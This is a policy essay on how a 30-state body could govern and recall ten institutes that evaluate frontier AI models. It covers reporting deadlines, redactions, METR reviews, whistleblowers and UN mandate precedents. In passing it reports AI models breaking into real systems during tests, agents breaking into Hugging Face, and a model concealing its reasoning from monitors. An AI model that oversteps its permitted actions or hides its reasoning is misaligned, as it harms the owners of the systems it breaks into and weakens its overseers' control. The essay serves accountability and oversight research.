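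Immediate notice matters most when a model crosses a capability threshold. In September 2026, shortly before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said that the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The 30 would want to hear sooner, so the deadline for notifying them should run from the day a planned test ends. If it ran from the day the group "confirmed" the result, the group could delay notice by continuing to check. A provisional notice within 24 hours and a confirmed one two weeks later would cause some false alarms but leave much less room for delay.

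Some notices do not depend on test results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check the notification before letting the training start. The ten would then know which models to expect, and developers would find it harder to keep a model from being tested.

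Nobody can report an incident they have overlooked. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anyone who reports "no incidents" should therefore also state how widely they searched.

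### Reasons to withhold information

The best reason to withhold information is that it would help an attacker. If a model finds a flaw in hospital software, publishing the details of the attack endangers hospitals until the software's maker fixes the flaw. Publishing the model's score is usually harmless, though sometimes attackers can learn where to look from just the name of the flawed software. An institute could abuse this reason by marking a whole transcript as dangerous to hide the embarrassing fact that it tested the wrong version of the model.

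Developers also have trade secrets, and they would give outside evaluators little access if the evaluators could publish them. But a person familiar with the companies' negotiations told Reuters that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk (Reuters report in NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). For example, a training method may explain why a model has started to conceal its reasoning. A rule that keeps all trade secrets out of reports would let a developer remove that explanation and leave only a description of the behavior.

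Secrecy is hardest to challenge when a government cites national security, because it can classify its justification along with the result. Outsiders then can't tell whether it is protecting its own networks or wants to use a newly found flaw for spying before other countries fix it.

The 30 need these exceptions, but they can make them harder to abuse. They should label each omission with the reason for it, the person who decided on it and its expiry date. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts its own information into six levels, from public to material that only a few of its staff may see. A group of states could probably manage with four levels.

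### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the company's August report, which included material left out of the public version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, though mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

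Someone with only the public version could not have discovered this. Every sentence in it could have been accurate, because the difference lay in which examples the company had included. Jurkovic and colleagues could report the problem without revealing the examples, but only because Anthropic let them. The company had the right to redact the review or stop its publication and did neither, although METR made minor changes to wording and methodology after the company commented.

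For the November review, METR had wider access, including internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

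This time Anthropic redacted some of the findings. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR said these included some that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up. The second reason is a serious one if speed is itself the danger.

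In both reviews, the missing material made the situation look worse. Two reviews of one company's report don't establish a general rule, but a company summarising evidence about itself has an obvious reason to leave out the worst of it. A body that sees only summaries can't correct for this by reading them more carefully, so it needs someone who has read both versions to say whether the missing material would change the conclusion, and in which direction.

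METR already does part of this. Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no other redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it says so. A sentence like that gives away almost nothing, but evaluators need the developer's permission to write it. Their terms have varied:

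| Review | Developer's control over publication | What the evaluators could say about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | Could redact or veto, and did neither | That there were none |
| Anthropic, automated research | Could redact non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them |
| OpenAI, monitoring system | Could redact; public got only a broad summary | Nothing on their own authority |

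The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August 2026. They gave the company a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

Under newer terms with METR, Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can still demand narrow redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what they cover. NDTV reports that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the company's approval to publish. If one of the ten institutes accepted terms like that lowest level's, it could be required to send the 30 a report that those terms didn't allow it to share.

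Even if a statement that nothing important is missing is honest, the members must still trust somebody's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that such trust isn't enough, because the science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is too young to have settled methods. If experts don't agree on what counts as strong evidence, their conclusions are hard to use without the evidence behind them. The group should therefore release as much evidence as it safely can with the statement.

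### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to newer forms of encryption. That week it also warned that recent discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*.

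The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The reason for keeping the methods secret is clear, but the reason for withholding the dates is less obvious. The dates might help a rival work out how quickly unreleased models are improving. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how long the US government had a warning that also concerned every other country.

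The companies do not mention telling any other government. Washington may have briefed some of its allies, but it would have decided which ones and when.

The American government also had mixed interests. The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so a weakness that only it knows about is both a danger and an opportunity. There is no sign that it has exploited these weaknesses. According to the New York Times, it had asked the companies to suspend their cryptography research, but their statement suggests that they are continuing, as AFP noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

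If the 30 states had already given the ten their model mandate, it would have required nothing here, because the companies made the discoveries themselves and the mandate binds only the institutes. Its threshold also concerns breaking into practice networks, and a model might be bad at that but excellent at mathematics. To cover a case like this, the 30 would need to add to their list of urgent events any serious weakness in technology on which their public services depend. The institutes would also have to make developers promise, in their access agreements, to pass on such discoveries.

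With those two additions, the members could have received a short notice within a day or so of the discovery, with the date, a warning that cryptography in current use had a serious weakness, and advice to switch to post-quantum standards. These newer methods are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say they don't share the weaknesses because they use different mathematics. A government could have started the switch without knowing how the attack worked, although it would have had trouble deciding which systems to replace first.

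Even a short notice to 30 governments could leak. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios's point that it is hard to warn the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI. Waiting is also risky. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's security would stop ordinary attackers but not espionage by foreign states, so a hostile government could already have learned the secret while most of the 30 were still waiting for permission to hear it. These risks seem a good reason to send a notice early and leave out the method.

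The members would still want proof. In July Anthropic published attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack was also easy to check, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered keys.

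If the code had to stay secret, a member could instead create a new pair of keys, publish the public key, keep the private one, and ask the group to forge the member's signature on a message the member chooses. A valid signature would show that the attack works without revealing how. But this test is useful only for a complete attack that runs in a reasonable time. If the discovery only made codebreaking somewhat faster, the group would have no forged signature to show. Experts would have to examine the mathematics, and the members would need to decide which experts could see it.

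### Protected channels for evaluators and company staff

A report can also be incomplete because someone was afraid to speak. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among four ways to verify developers' claims, along with audits, software and hardware. Under the Paris Call, governments plan to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisals, according to ABC Color. The United States didn't sign the Call, so a researcher in California who contacted the French government might get a sympathetic hearing but have very little protection against retaliation by an American employer.

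A month before the Paris meeting, a dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it is to judge such a case from outside. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, which was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives the researchers' side. Korbak said the company objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave this reason only verbally and without details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Korbak believed the real cause was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni thought the company was implying a leak of its intellectual property, and denied that there had been one. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI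 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' letter said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that their dismissals would make former colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries its full statement, in which the company says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and forgives good-faith mistakes. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It declined to debate the details publicly because it generally keeps employment matters private.

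The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI had good grounds for firing the three researchers. A company that opens its systems to evaluators must be able to stop its staff from handing over material that the agreement doesn't cover. But OpenAI hasn't explained the additional breach, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company hasn't said whether the three knew what the breach was. Mowshowitz, who sympathizes with the researchers, says most outside commentators believed them.

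Whichever side is right, evaluators lose information. Engineers who don't know which conversations could get them dismissed will probably say less, so the evaluators' report will contain less even if nothing is redacted. The institutes' agreements with developers should therefore state in writing what staff may discuss with them. If a developer dismisses somebody after such a conversation, it should have to give its reasons in writing to a neutral reviewer with security clearance. OpenAI could have shown such a reviewer its evidence without publishing it, and the researchers could have responded to it.

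Evaluators at the ten institutes need a similar channel, in case the pressure comes from their own governments. The 30 could name a small office, independent of the companies and the institutes, to which anyone could report a suppressed result. At present, some people feel they have to resign before they can speak. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts how David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with major launches, left in October and then publicly criticized the company's safety culture.

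### A tiered report on one finding

Suppose one of the ten institutes tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The model solves 120 of 200 hacking tasks, passing the 50% threshold. In one task it breaks in through a previously unknown flaw in software that hospitals use. The institute also sees records showing which change in training produced the new ability.

The institute would tell the software's maker about the flaw immediately. Everybody else would receive a different amount of information:

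| Recipient | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The developer's name, the score and its margin of error, the evaluators' level of access, and the number of items withheld for each reason | Within 30 days, or before release if that is sooner |
| All 30 members | The same, plus the model's name, the kinds of system at risk, advice on protecting them, and a numbered list of withheld items | Provisional notice within 24 hours |
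| A cleared committee | Complete logs, the flaw, the prompts and tools, and the training records | Within a week, in a secure reading room |
| The host state | The members' report, the flaw, and any further evidence it needs to deal with the developer | At the same time as the members |

The committee might have seven people with security clearance, each from a different state, and at least four of them from the 20 states outside the group. Keeping it small would reduce the risk of leaks. If each state had an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45% with 30 states and 13% with seven. The 2% is invented, but the difference would remain large for any similar figure.

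Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen an access key for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Members need notice within a day so that they can protect their hospitals, even if the software's maker takes weeks to fix the flaw. The public can wait a little longer, because the existence of an unreleased model is commercially sensitive, but should learn the model's score before it goes on sale.

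The host state should not get the report early or edit the version sent to the other members. But if the institute is in the host state, national law may require it to tell its own government first. The members' report should therefore record when each government learned the results. Before testing starts, the institute would also have to secure the right to show the developer's training records to the committee.

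### When a member suspects the group of hiding a result

Suppose one of the 20 has a worse suspicion: that the ten also tested the model's safeguards in Swahili, got a terrible result, and left it out to spare the developer. The numbered list of withheld items wouldn't help, since a group hiding a result would leave it off the list too.

Members need a record made before anyone knew the results, so the institutes should give them a list of every planned test at the start of each round, and later report either a result or an explanation for each one. If the list includes a Swahili test and no result follows, every member can see the gap. The institutes could still run unlisted tests. But if they work on the developer's computers, the developer's records will show how often they ran the model, and the committee can compare that number with the reports. This wouldn't catch an institute and a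 developer that had agreed to hide a result.

An institute might also alter its logs after seeing an embarrassing result. It could make this detectable by sending all 30 members a digital fingerprint of each log as soon as a test ends. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but the committee can later use it to check that the log it reads has not been altered.

The suspicious member could then ask the committee whether there is an unreported result and whether it would change the conclusion. The committee would have 14 days to answer, and could have another institute repeat the Swahili test if the logs were inconclusive. It might also be able to check a score on hardware designed for confidential computing. With this method, the developer and the evaluators agree on the code, privately supply the model and the test questions respectively, and learn only the final result.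 The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that this probably wouldn't be secure against every state.

If the committee says that nothing is missing, the member still has to trust it. The member would probably find this easier if it had helped to choose the committee. It would probably also help if the logs became public after two years unless the committee gave a reason to keep them secret, because a committee that had lied would then expect to be found out.

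The procedure fails if the host state also withholds part of the log from the committee on grounds of national security. The committee can't confirm that nothing important is missing from a log it hasn't read in full. It should answer that it can't tell, and the members should treat that answer as cautiously as an inconclusive test.

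## Changing, suspending or ending the mandate

The 30 members may find that the ten did hide the Swahili result, or that one institute keeps testing the wrong version of a model. They may also have no complaint, and simply want different tests because the risks have changed. Their power of recall can take five forms:

- Amendment: the members change the task, the list of developers or the threshold and keep the same evaluators.
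- Suspension: the evaluators stop work for a fixed time, for instance while somebody checks their logs.
- Replacement: one institute loses its part of the work and another takes it over, while the rest carry on.
- Termination: the members end the whole mandate before its final date.
- Expiry: the mandate ends on a set date unless the members vote to renew it.

Members who want to amend or terminate a mandate have to gather votes to do so, whereas when a mandate expires, its supporters have to gather votes to renew it. Members also need options short of termination, because without them they could not remove one careless institute from a group of ten without also dismissing the nine good ones.

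### The votes in a body of 30

Suppose all ten entrusted states want to keep the task. The table gives the number of the other 20 that would have to vote for recall:

| Voting rule | The ten may vote | The ten may not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Recall is impossible | 20 |
| Two thirds | 20 | 14 |
| Simple majority | 16 | 11 |

Under consensus, any one of the ten entrusted states can block recall. A two-thirds rule would require 20 of the 30 votes, so if the ten opposed recall, all 20 states outside the group would have to support it. One government that relies on an entrusted state for trade or defence could then prevent recall by staying away from the vote.

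The table assumes that absent and abstaining states count towards the total. If only votes for and against are counted, a two-thirds majority still requires 20 votes, because the votes in favour must be double the ten against. But a simple majority then requires only 11, so the members should write down which method they mean.

The ten could fairly object to losing their votes, since they are also members and probably pay for most of the work. That is a good reason to let them vote on what to test, but a weaker reason to let them judge their own performance. Barring only the state whose institute is in trouble would achieve little if the other nine vote together. A two-thirds majority of the remaining 29 members would still require 20 votes, so the nine could protect that state unless all 20 outsiders voted against it.

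An expiry date greatly changes how many states it takes to end the mandate. If the mandate lapses unless two thirds of all 30 renew it, renewal takes 20 votes, and 11 states can end the mandate by withholding theirs. If the ten may not vote on renewal, seven states are enough. If renewal needs consensus, any single state can end the testing, including one whose company has just had a bad result.

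### Iraq and the reverse veto

A mandate with no end date can be hard to withdraw, as the UN Security Council has found when authorising the use of force. An authorisation needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Ending an authorisation takes another decision under the same rule, so a single permanent member can keep one with no end date in force for as long as it wants. The international lawyer David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

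In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the Council authorised the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq did not leave by 15 January. It asked them for regular updates but set no end date. Those states drove Iraq out within about six weeks of attacking. In 2003, the United States and Britain cited the same authorisation to justify invading Iraq, arguing that Iraq had revived it by breaking the terms of the 1991 ceasefire. Many governments and lawyers rejected this argument. But the Council could not settle the dispute by declaring the authorisation over, because either country could have vetoed the declaration.

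Caron suggested that the Council could write a different voting rule for ending a measure into the resolution that created it. The Council has more often used end dates. It gave a French-led force in Rwanda two months in 1994, and NATO's force in Bosnia about a year in 1995. With an end date, any permanent member can stop a mission by vetoing its extension, whereas without one, any of them can keep it going by vetoing its termination. But this works only if the resolution makes the mandate expire unless the Council renews it. The Kosovo mandate continued automatically after its first 12 months, and NATO troops were still there 25 years later.

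### Who decides what the mandate means: Libya in 2011

On 17 March 2011 the Council authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces, short of occupying the country. Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. France, Britain and the United States began air strikes two days later, and NATO took command at the end of the month. The UN secretary-general had to report to the Council every month, but the authorisation had no end date.

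NATO aircraft kept attacking government forces as rebels advanced on them, and France dropped weapons to the rebels. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, joined Russia, China and India in complaining that the intervening states were using a civilian-protection mandate to overthrow a government.

The intervening states answered that civilians would not be safe while Gaddafi's forces kept attacking them. In a joint article that April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. NATO named three conditions for stopping: an end to attacks on civilians, the return of government troops to their bases, and free passage for aid.

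The phrase "all necessary measures" does not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice the intervening states decided, and because three of them held vetoes, their critics could not withdraw the mandate. The Council had set no deadline, but NATO approved its operation for 90 days at a time. The Council ended the mandate on 31 October, 11 days after Gaddafi's death.

Brazil tried to draw a general lesson. President Dilma Rousseff proposed "responsibility while protecting" at the General Assembly that September, and Brazil (2011) sent the UN a concept note on it in November. Among other things, the note called for better Council procedures to monitor how states interpret and carry out its resolutions, and for holding those states accountable. Brazil's foreign minister, Antonio de Aguiar Patriota, took part in a debate on the idea at UN headquarters the following February, according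 to the Brazilian government (2012). Kai Michael Kenkel, in *Brazil and the Responsibility While Protecting Initiative* (2016), writes that Brazil had previously held strictly to non-intervention, so even its conditional acceptance of force was a concession. Western governments still worried that the conditions would delay urgent action, and the Council did not adopt the procedures.

Closer monitoring would have given the critics better evidence, but they would still have lacked the votes. A 90-day mandate would have let Russia or China stop the operation in mid-June, two months before the rebels took Tripoli. Stopping then might have protected the Council's authority but harmed Libyan civilians. The deadline would also have given Gaddafi a reason to hold out until it passed. An AI developer could similarly delay access until the testers' mandate ran out. The 30 could prevent this by automatically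 extending the mandate for any test that a developer had delayed.

They should also prevent the ten from having the final say on what their own mandate means. For example, the ten might decide that "cyberattacks" includes helping their security services find flaws to use for spying. Any member should be able to ask the body's legal adviser for an interpretation, and the ten should have to follow it unless the members vote to change it.

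### Deadlines in Haiti and Gaza

The Council's recent mandates have end dates and fuller reporting terms than the one for Iraq:

| Mandate | End date when adopted | Reports to the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990 | None | Regular, with no set dates |
| Libya, 2011 | None | Monthly, from the secretary-general |
| Haiti, 2023 | 12 months, with a review after nine | Regular, with no set dates |
| Haiti, 2025 | 12 months | Quarterly, plus measures of success within nine months |
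| Gaza, 2025 | 31 December 2027 | Written report every six months |

In October 2023 the UN Security Council authorised a Kenya-led mission to help Haiti's police fight gangs. Russia abstained, complaining that nobody had told it how the mission would withdraw, while the United Arab Emirates praised the time limit and the review (United Nations, *Security Council Authorizes Multinational Security Support Mission for Haiti*, 2023). A year later the mission had about 410 police officers in Haiti, and governments expected it to grow to around 2,500. The Council still renewed it for another 12 months (Mishra, *Security Council renews Haiti mission mandate, calls for more action against gangs*, 2024).

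In September 2025, the Council restructured the mission instead of just renewing its mandate. Under *Resolution 2793* (UN Security Council, 2025), the mission became the Gang Suppression Force, with up to 5,550 personnel, the power to operate independently of the Haitian police, and logistical support from a new UN office. Its leaders had to present measures of success and objectives with target dates leading to "an end-state", which partly addressed Russia's complaint from two years earlier. China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes Transition of Multinational Security Support Mission in Haiti* (2025).

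The expiry date probably helped, because it forced governments to decide what to do about a weak mission they might otherwise have left alone. But the Council kept less control over individuals than over the force as a whole. A Standing Group of Partners (Canada, El Salvador, Guatemala, Jamaica, Kenya, the Bahamas and the United States) provides strategic direction and selects the commander. The Council can let the force expire, but if it only wants a better commander, it has to persuade those seven states or pass a new resolution. The 30 could avoid this by keeping for themselves the power to replace an institute.

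On 29 September 2026 the Council extended the force again, this time for only six months, to 31 March 2027. Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026) gives the vote as 12 to none, with the same three abstentions. According to Infobae's *El Consejo de Seguridad prorroga seis meses la misión contra pandillas* (2026), the Council also asked for reports every six months on progress towards the earlier objectives, and the UN secretary-general urged governments to deploy the missing personnel faster. If the reports keep to that schedule, members may see only one before they have to vote again.

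In November 2025 the Council issued a longer mandate for Gaza, authorising a Board of Peace to oversee a transitional administration, and an International Stabilization Force to provide security. The United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025) records that both may operate until the end of 2027, "subject to further Council action". China, which abstained along with Russia, objected that the text was vague about both bodies' structure, composition and terms of reference. Slovenia, which voted in favour, also wanted clear terms of reference for the Board.

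The words "subject to further Council action" let the Council end the mandate early. But the United States proposed the plan and can veto any such decision, and President Trump chairs the Board, as Southey (2025) explains in *The Security Council as Architect?*. The reverse veto therefore lasts a little over 25 months, after which any permanent member can block an extension. This is a large improvement on Iraq, but a mistake made in the first month could still last for two years.

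The Board has kept to its reporting duty, although the force it reported on had not yet entered Gaza. The Board of Peace (2026) covered the period up to 14 May in its first report and delivered another on 17 November. ETV Bharat's *Board Of Peace Delivers Bleak Report On Gaza, Warning Of Ceasefire Collapse* (2026) describes how the Board blamed the delays on continued fighting and missing Israeli approvals, and asked the Council to press both sides.

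That began to change at the end of November. Israel signed an agreement on the force's status, which opened the way for a first deployment (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*). On 29 November Israel approved an "initial pilot" solely to disarm Hamas (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026), although the Council had also told the force to secure borders, protect aid and train police. The force's commander, Major-General Jasper Jeffers, said on 3 December that up to 500 personnel would enter within 60 days, and he described a broader purpose than Israel had, including establishing security (The Straits Times, *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says*). A government that controls entry can evidently try to narrow a mandate without a Council vote. A developer that admitted the ten only for cyber tests would have similar power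 over the 30.

### Why the members might keep a bad group

A legal power to dismiss somebody is of little use if nobody else can do the job. China or Russia alone could have ended either Haiti mission by vetoing a renewal. Both had doubts about the missions from the beginning, but they let them continue each time. Neither had another force ready to send, and the Council had taken about a year to answer Haiti's original appeal for help.

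Economists and political scientists study this problem with principal–agent theory. A principal, such as an employer or a group of states, gives work to an agent that knows more about the work and has interests of its own. The agent may do less than it promised, or use the task to pursue its own aims. The principal can respond by choosing agents carefully, demanding reports, checking the work, and threatening to punish or dismiss the agent. The political scientist Mark Pollack applied the theory to the EU in *Delegation, Agency, and Agenda Setting in the European Community* (1997), arguing that an agent's freedom depends partly on how many governments must agree to overrule it or change its mandate, and on what happens if they cannot agree. The votes in the 30-state body matter for the same reasons.

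Even if the 20 had the votes to end the mandate, the ten would keep nearly everything needed for testing. Their national institutes employ the evaluators, wrote the test tasks and the software that runs them, and signed the agreements with developers. The institutes' staff also know things that no report contains, such as which tools a particular company's models handle badly. The ten could continue testing for their own governments, while the 20 would have no test results.

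A simple calculation shows how much bad work this could oblige the members to accept. Suppose the mandate has 24 months left, and developers' models show one new dangerous ability each month. The ten have become careless and find 60% of these abilities. A replacement would find none for the first 12 months, while it hired staff, built tests and got access, and 90% after that.

- If the members keep the ten, they can expect to learn of 0.6 × 24 ≈ 14 dangerous abilities.
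- If they switch, they can expect to learn of 0.9 × 12 ≈ 11.

The members would do better to keep the careless group. The ten could let their detection rate fall to 45% before switching became worthwhile, and they might realise this. If the replacement could start after three months, the members could expect it to find 0.9 × 21 ≈ 19, and switching would be worthwhile once the ten's rate fell below about 79%. These numbers are invented, and the members would have trouble measuring any group's detection rate. But the time a replacement needs affects how seriously the ten will take the threat of recall.

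The members must also check the ten's work to judge whether the power of recall is effective, because how often they use it does not show this. If they never dismiss anyone, the ten may be working well because they fear dismissal, or badly because they know it will not happen.

### Having a replacement ready

The most useful remedy is probably a second evaluator that already does some of the work. The OPCW can suspend four laboratories because it has 29, and the FAA could take back the job of issuing certificates from Boeing because it had its own inspectors. Having ten institutes provides some protection of this kind, but if only one of them has staff cleared to test models for help with nuclear weapons, the members could not run those tests without it. They should list who would take over each kind of test and how long that would take.

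A reserve institute that runs no tests will fall behind, so the members could give it perhaps a fifth of the testing in every round, including some tests that the main institute also runs. This costs more, but it also gives the members the second set of results they need to check the first.

The members could require institutes to deposit copies of their test suites, meaning the tasks, the software and the grading rules. Copies could leak, and a developer that obtained the tasks could train its model on them. A single sealed copy held by the members' own specialists would be safer than separate copies in 30 capitals. The deposit should also be tested, for example by having the reserve institute run a stored suite once a year using only the deposited material. Missing software or instructions are much easier to replace while the original evaluators are still cooperating.

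Having even a complete test suite would not give evaluators the skill of getting a model's best performance, and the tasks would go out of date. Staff exchanges would do more to pass on that skill, particularly if visiting evaluators helped run the tests instead of watching.

Access agreements may be the hardest thing to transfer. The model mandate requires an institute that loses its place to give up its access, but does not transfer that access to anyone else. In Haiti, the Council turned the old mission into a new force with one vote in September 2025, but the Haitian government and the force did not sign the agreement confirming the force's legal personality until July 2026. New evaluators could face a similar delay with every developer.

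To avoid this, each agreement could grant access to whichever institute the members appoint from a list that the developer has already accepted. The developer could object to adding a new institute to the list only with evidence of poor security or a conflict of interest. Developers would probably still resist admitting institutes they don't know, and a host state could refuse to admit a foreign one. At least one institute on each list should therefore be able to work under the host state's security rules.

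Whatever the agreements allow, the outgoing institute should have to help its successor for about three months. It will be reluctant, so the members could withhold part of its payment until the successor has repeated one of the outgoing institute's tests.

### The cost of short mandates

When a group is difficult to replace, making it seek renewal every six months can stop it from ignoring its members for long. But such short mandates also expose it to pressure from members that dislike its results. Suppose an institute finds in month five that a popular model has reached the threshold for cyberattacks. Under the two-thirds rule, the developer's home government and its allies need 11 votes to block renewal. Even if nobody threatens the institute, its director will know that publishing before the vote could end the mandate.

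Short mandates also discourage the investment that good testing needs. Few specialists would leave a secure job for a six-month post, and an institute has little reason to spend four months building a test it may use only once. It may instead reuse old tests and avoid difficult developers. The 24 months in the model mandate therefore seems about right, provided members can deal with serious failures sooner.

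The members could combine a longer term with the following voting rules:

The 20 members outside the Group vote on suspension, replacement and termination. Eleven of them may suspend an institute for up to 60 days. Fourteen may replace an institute or end the mandate, after giving written reasons and hearing the institute's reply. They may not replace an institute or end the mandate within 90 days of a report that a model has reached the threshold, unless their specialists have found a serious fault in the test. In month 18, all 30 members decide by simple majority whether to renew the mandate. If they do not, the institutes finish the tests they have begun and hand over their work.

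Suspension takes fewer votes than replacement because the members can easily reverse it. The 60-day limit prevents 11 states from using repeated suspensions to remove an institute without the votes needed to replace it, as long as they cannot suspend it twice for the same reason. Renewal takes a simple majority of 16 votes, so 15 states would have to withhold theirs to end the work. Under a two-thirds rule, 11 could end it. The ten may vote on renewal because it is partly a decision about whether the body still wants any testing, but they would need at least six outsiders to join them.

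The 90-day rule protects an institute that reports a danger, but an institute that expected dismissal could try to avoid it by raising a false alarm. The specialists would have to check any such report quickly. The members could dismiss the institute at once if the specialists found that it had invented the danger.

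## Accountability to states and people outside the group

Only the 30 members vote on renewal and recall. A careless test could hurt a hospital in a non-member country or a company whose model the ten have reported as dangerous, but neither has a vote.

### Four kinds of outsider

The 20 members that do no testing have the strongest claim to accountability, because the ten act on their behalf. They can reasonably demand reports, a say in which risks the ten test for, and the power to recall them.

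Non-member states have little claim to direct the work, since they neither gave the mandate nor pay for it, but they may still need its warnings. If the evaluating group finds that a new model can break into software that runs water treatment plants in 80 countries, a non-member with such a plant needs the warning as much as a member does, and sending it takes the members little effort.

When the ten give a company's model a bad report, the company may lose customers or a government may ban the model. Companies can expect the ten to treat them the same as their competitors, protect their trade secrets and correct mistakes, but not to give them a say in the verdict, since the companies have the most to gain from changing it.

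The people the models affect are in the weakest position. Someone who gets dangerous advice in Hausa, from a model that the ten tested only in English, probably doesn't know the ten exist. They can reasonably ask for somebody to look for the harms they face, for results they can read, and for compensation if a test damages something of theirs.

### Who is entitled to an answer

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability as a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. If the ten publish a score without having agreed how thorough a test should be, outsiders have the information that judging requires but no standard to apply. A non-member state that knows the ten broke their own rules can judge them but cannot impose sanctions.

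Accountability in this sense always comes after the event, as when an institute is dismissed for a bad report, though the threat of dismissal may also prevent mistakes. Requiring two institutes to sign a report before it goes out is a check rather than accountability, because it can stop a mistake.

Theorists disagree about who is entitled to hold the powerful accountable. Grant and Keohane distinguish a delegation model, in which people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it, from a participation model, in which they answer to those affected by what they do. This difference explains a long dispute about the World Bank. Its officials see themselves as closely supervised because they answer to their superiors and ultimately to governments, while its critics call it unaccountable because it does not answer to the people living where it funds projects. Both can be right. The ten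 could similarly satisfy all 30 members while ignoring a country where millions of people use the AI models.

Neither the participation model nor the delegation model is enough for AI testing. The participation model would require an electorate of billions, because frontier models affect almost everyone. Under the delegation model, the testers would answer only to those who gave them the mandate, and 30 governments might all prefer a reassuring result. Grant and Keohane distinguish an agent, who should do what the principal wants, from a trustee, who should use independent judgement within the duties of an office, as a judge does. The ten should act as agents when the members choose which risks to test, and as trustees when they report what they found.

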